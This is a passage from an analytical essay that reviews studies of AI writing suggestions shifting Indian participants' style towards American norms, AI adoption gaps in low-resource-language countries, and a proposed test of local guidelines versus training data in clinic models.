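The time savings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. But Indians accepted more suggestions and saved at least as much time in total. The paper also reports that Indians had to modify suggestions in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. With only 260 texts, that difference could easily be chance. It looked highly significant in the paper because the test treated repeated samples of the same texts as new data.

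The evidence is stronger that the suggestions changed what Indians wrote. A simple classifier could tell Indian texts from American ones 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI, and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with it. For the emails to a boss, which seldom mention anything Indian or American, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' usual style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians'. Corrected grammar does not explain the change, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

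The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but the details differed when they wrote with AI. One participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps, while a text written with AI described the festival as "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Three Indian participants with AI chose sushi as their favourite food and none without it did, though the groups were too small for this to mean much.

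In this experiment, Indians saved as much time as Americans, but their writing became less distinctively their own. If the study had measured only speed, they would have appeared well served. The participants were mostly graduates who regularly worked online in English, and the effect might be larger or smaller for other Indians. Infosys, Microsoft, Cornell and the US National Science Foundation funded the study.

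### Who uses AI at all

Trials show what happens to people who have a tool, but many people in poorly represented countries don't use one. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, uses the company's own usage data to estimate the share of working-age people who used AI in 147 countries and economies. In countries where a low-resource language dominates, the share was 9.9% in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Both figures had risen since 2024.

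Countries of the first kind also tend to be poorer, so Misra and colleagues adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. The gap shrank from more than 11 percentage points to 2.1, so most of the difference in use is associated with these factors rather than with language. The paper describes the remaining gap as about 20%, because 2.1 points is roughly a fifth of these countries' current use. The plausible range is 4% to 38%. Results from two of the paper's four methods were just compatible with no gap.

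The classification is also rough because it assigns each country one dominant language. Benin counts as a high-resource country, presumably because its official language is French, but many people there speak Fongbe, which has hardly any digital presence. If Fongbe speakers use AI less, this method counts their low use in the high-resource group and makes the language gap look smaller. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes that little research has examined which languages people use with the major AI products.

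Misra and colleagues write that better training data is "the only solution". Their study did not test this, because it did not measure how well the models worked in each language or whether use rose when the models improved. Low literacy, or the higher cost of processing languages such as Amharic, could also keep use down. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from wider use, although a finding that its products serve some countries badly is unflattering to the company.

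### Separating the data from the adaptation

In these studies, models improved notes, answers to written cases and writing speed despite a shortage of local training data. One reason may be that much of medicine is the same everywhere, so a model can learn it from other countries' textbooks. Local guidelines in the prompt may also have supplied what the training data lacked. The three clinic studies don't show how much the guidelines mattered, because none tested the same model without them.

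The method from Kano could answer this question safely because a physician treats every patient regardless of the model's advice. For each patient, researchers would collect advice from three versions of one model: one with a general prompt, one with local guidelines in the prompt, and one with the same guidelines and further training on local records. They would compare each version's advice with the physician's decisions and the laboratory results, before and after a health worker revised the plan in response.

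If the general version did as well as the others, the missing data would matter little for this kind of care. If the guidelines alone made up most of the difference, clinics could get most of the benefit from a good prompt, which is far cheaper than collecting thousands of records. If the third version did best, its lead would show how much the missing records weaken the model's advice, as in the last row of the invented example. Researchers would also need to run the comparison in a country such as the Netherlands, because local guidelines might improve a model's advice just as much where training data are plentiful.
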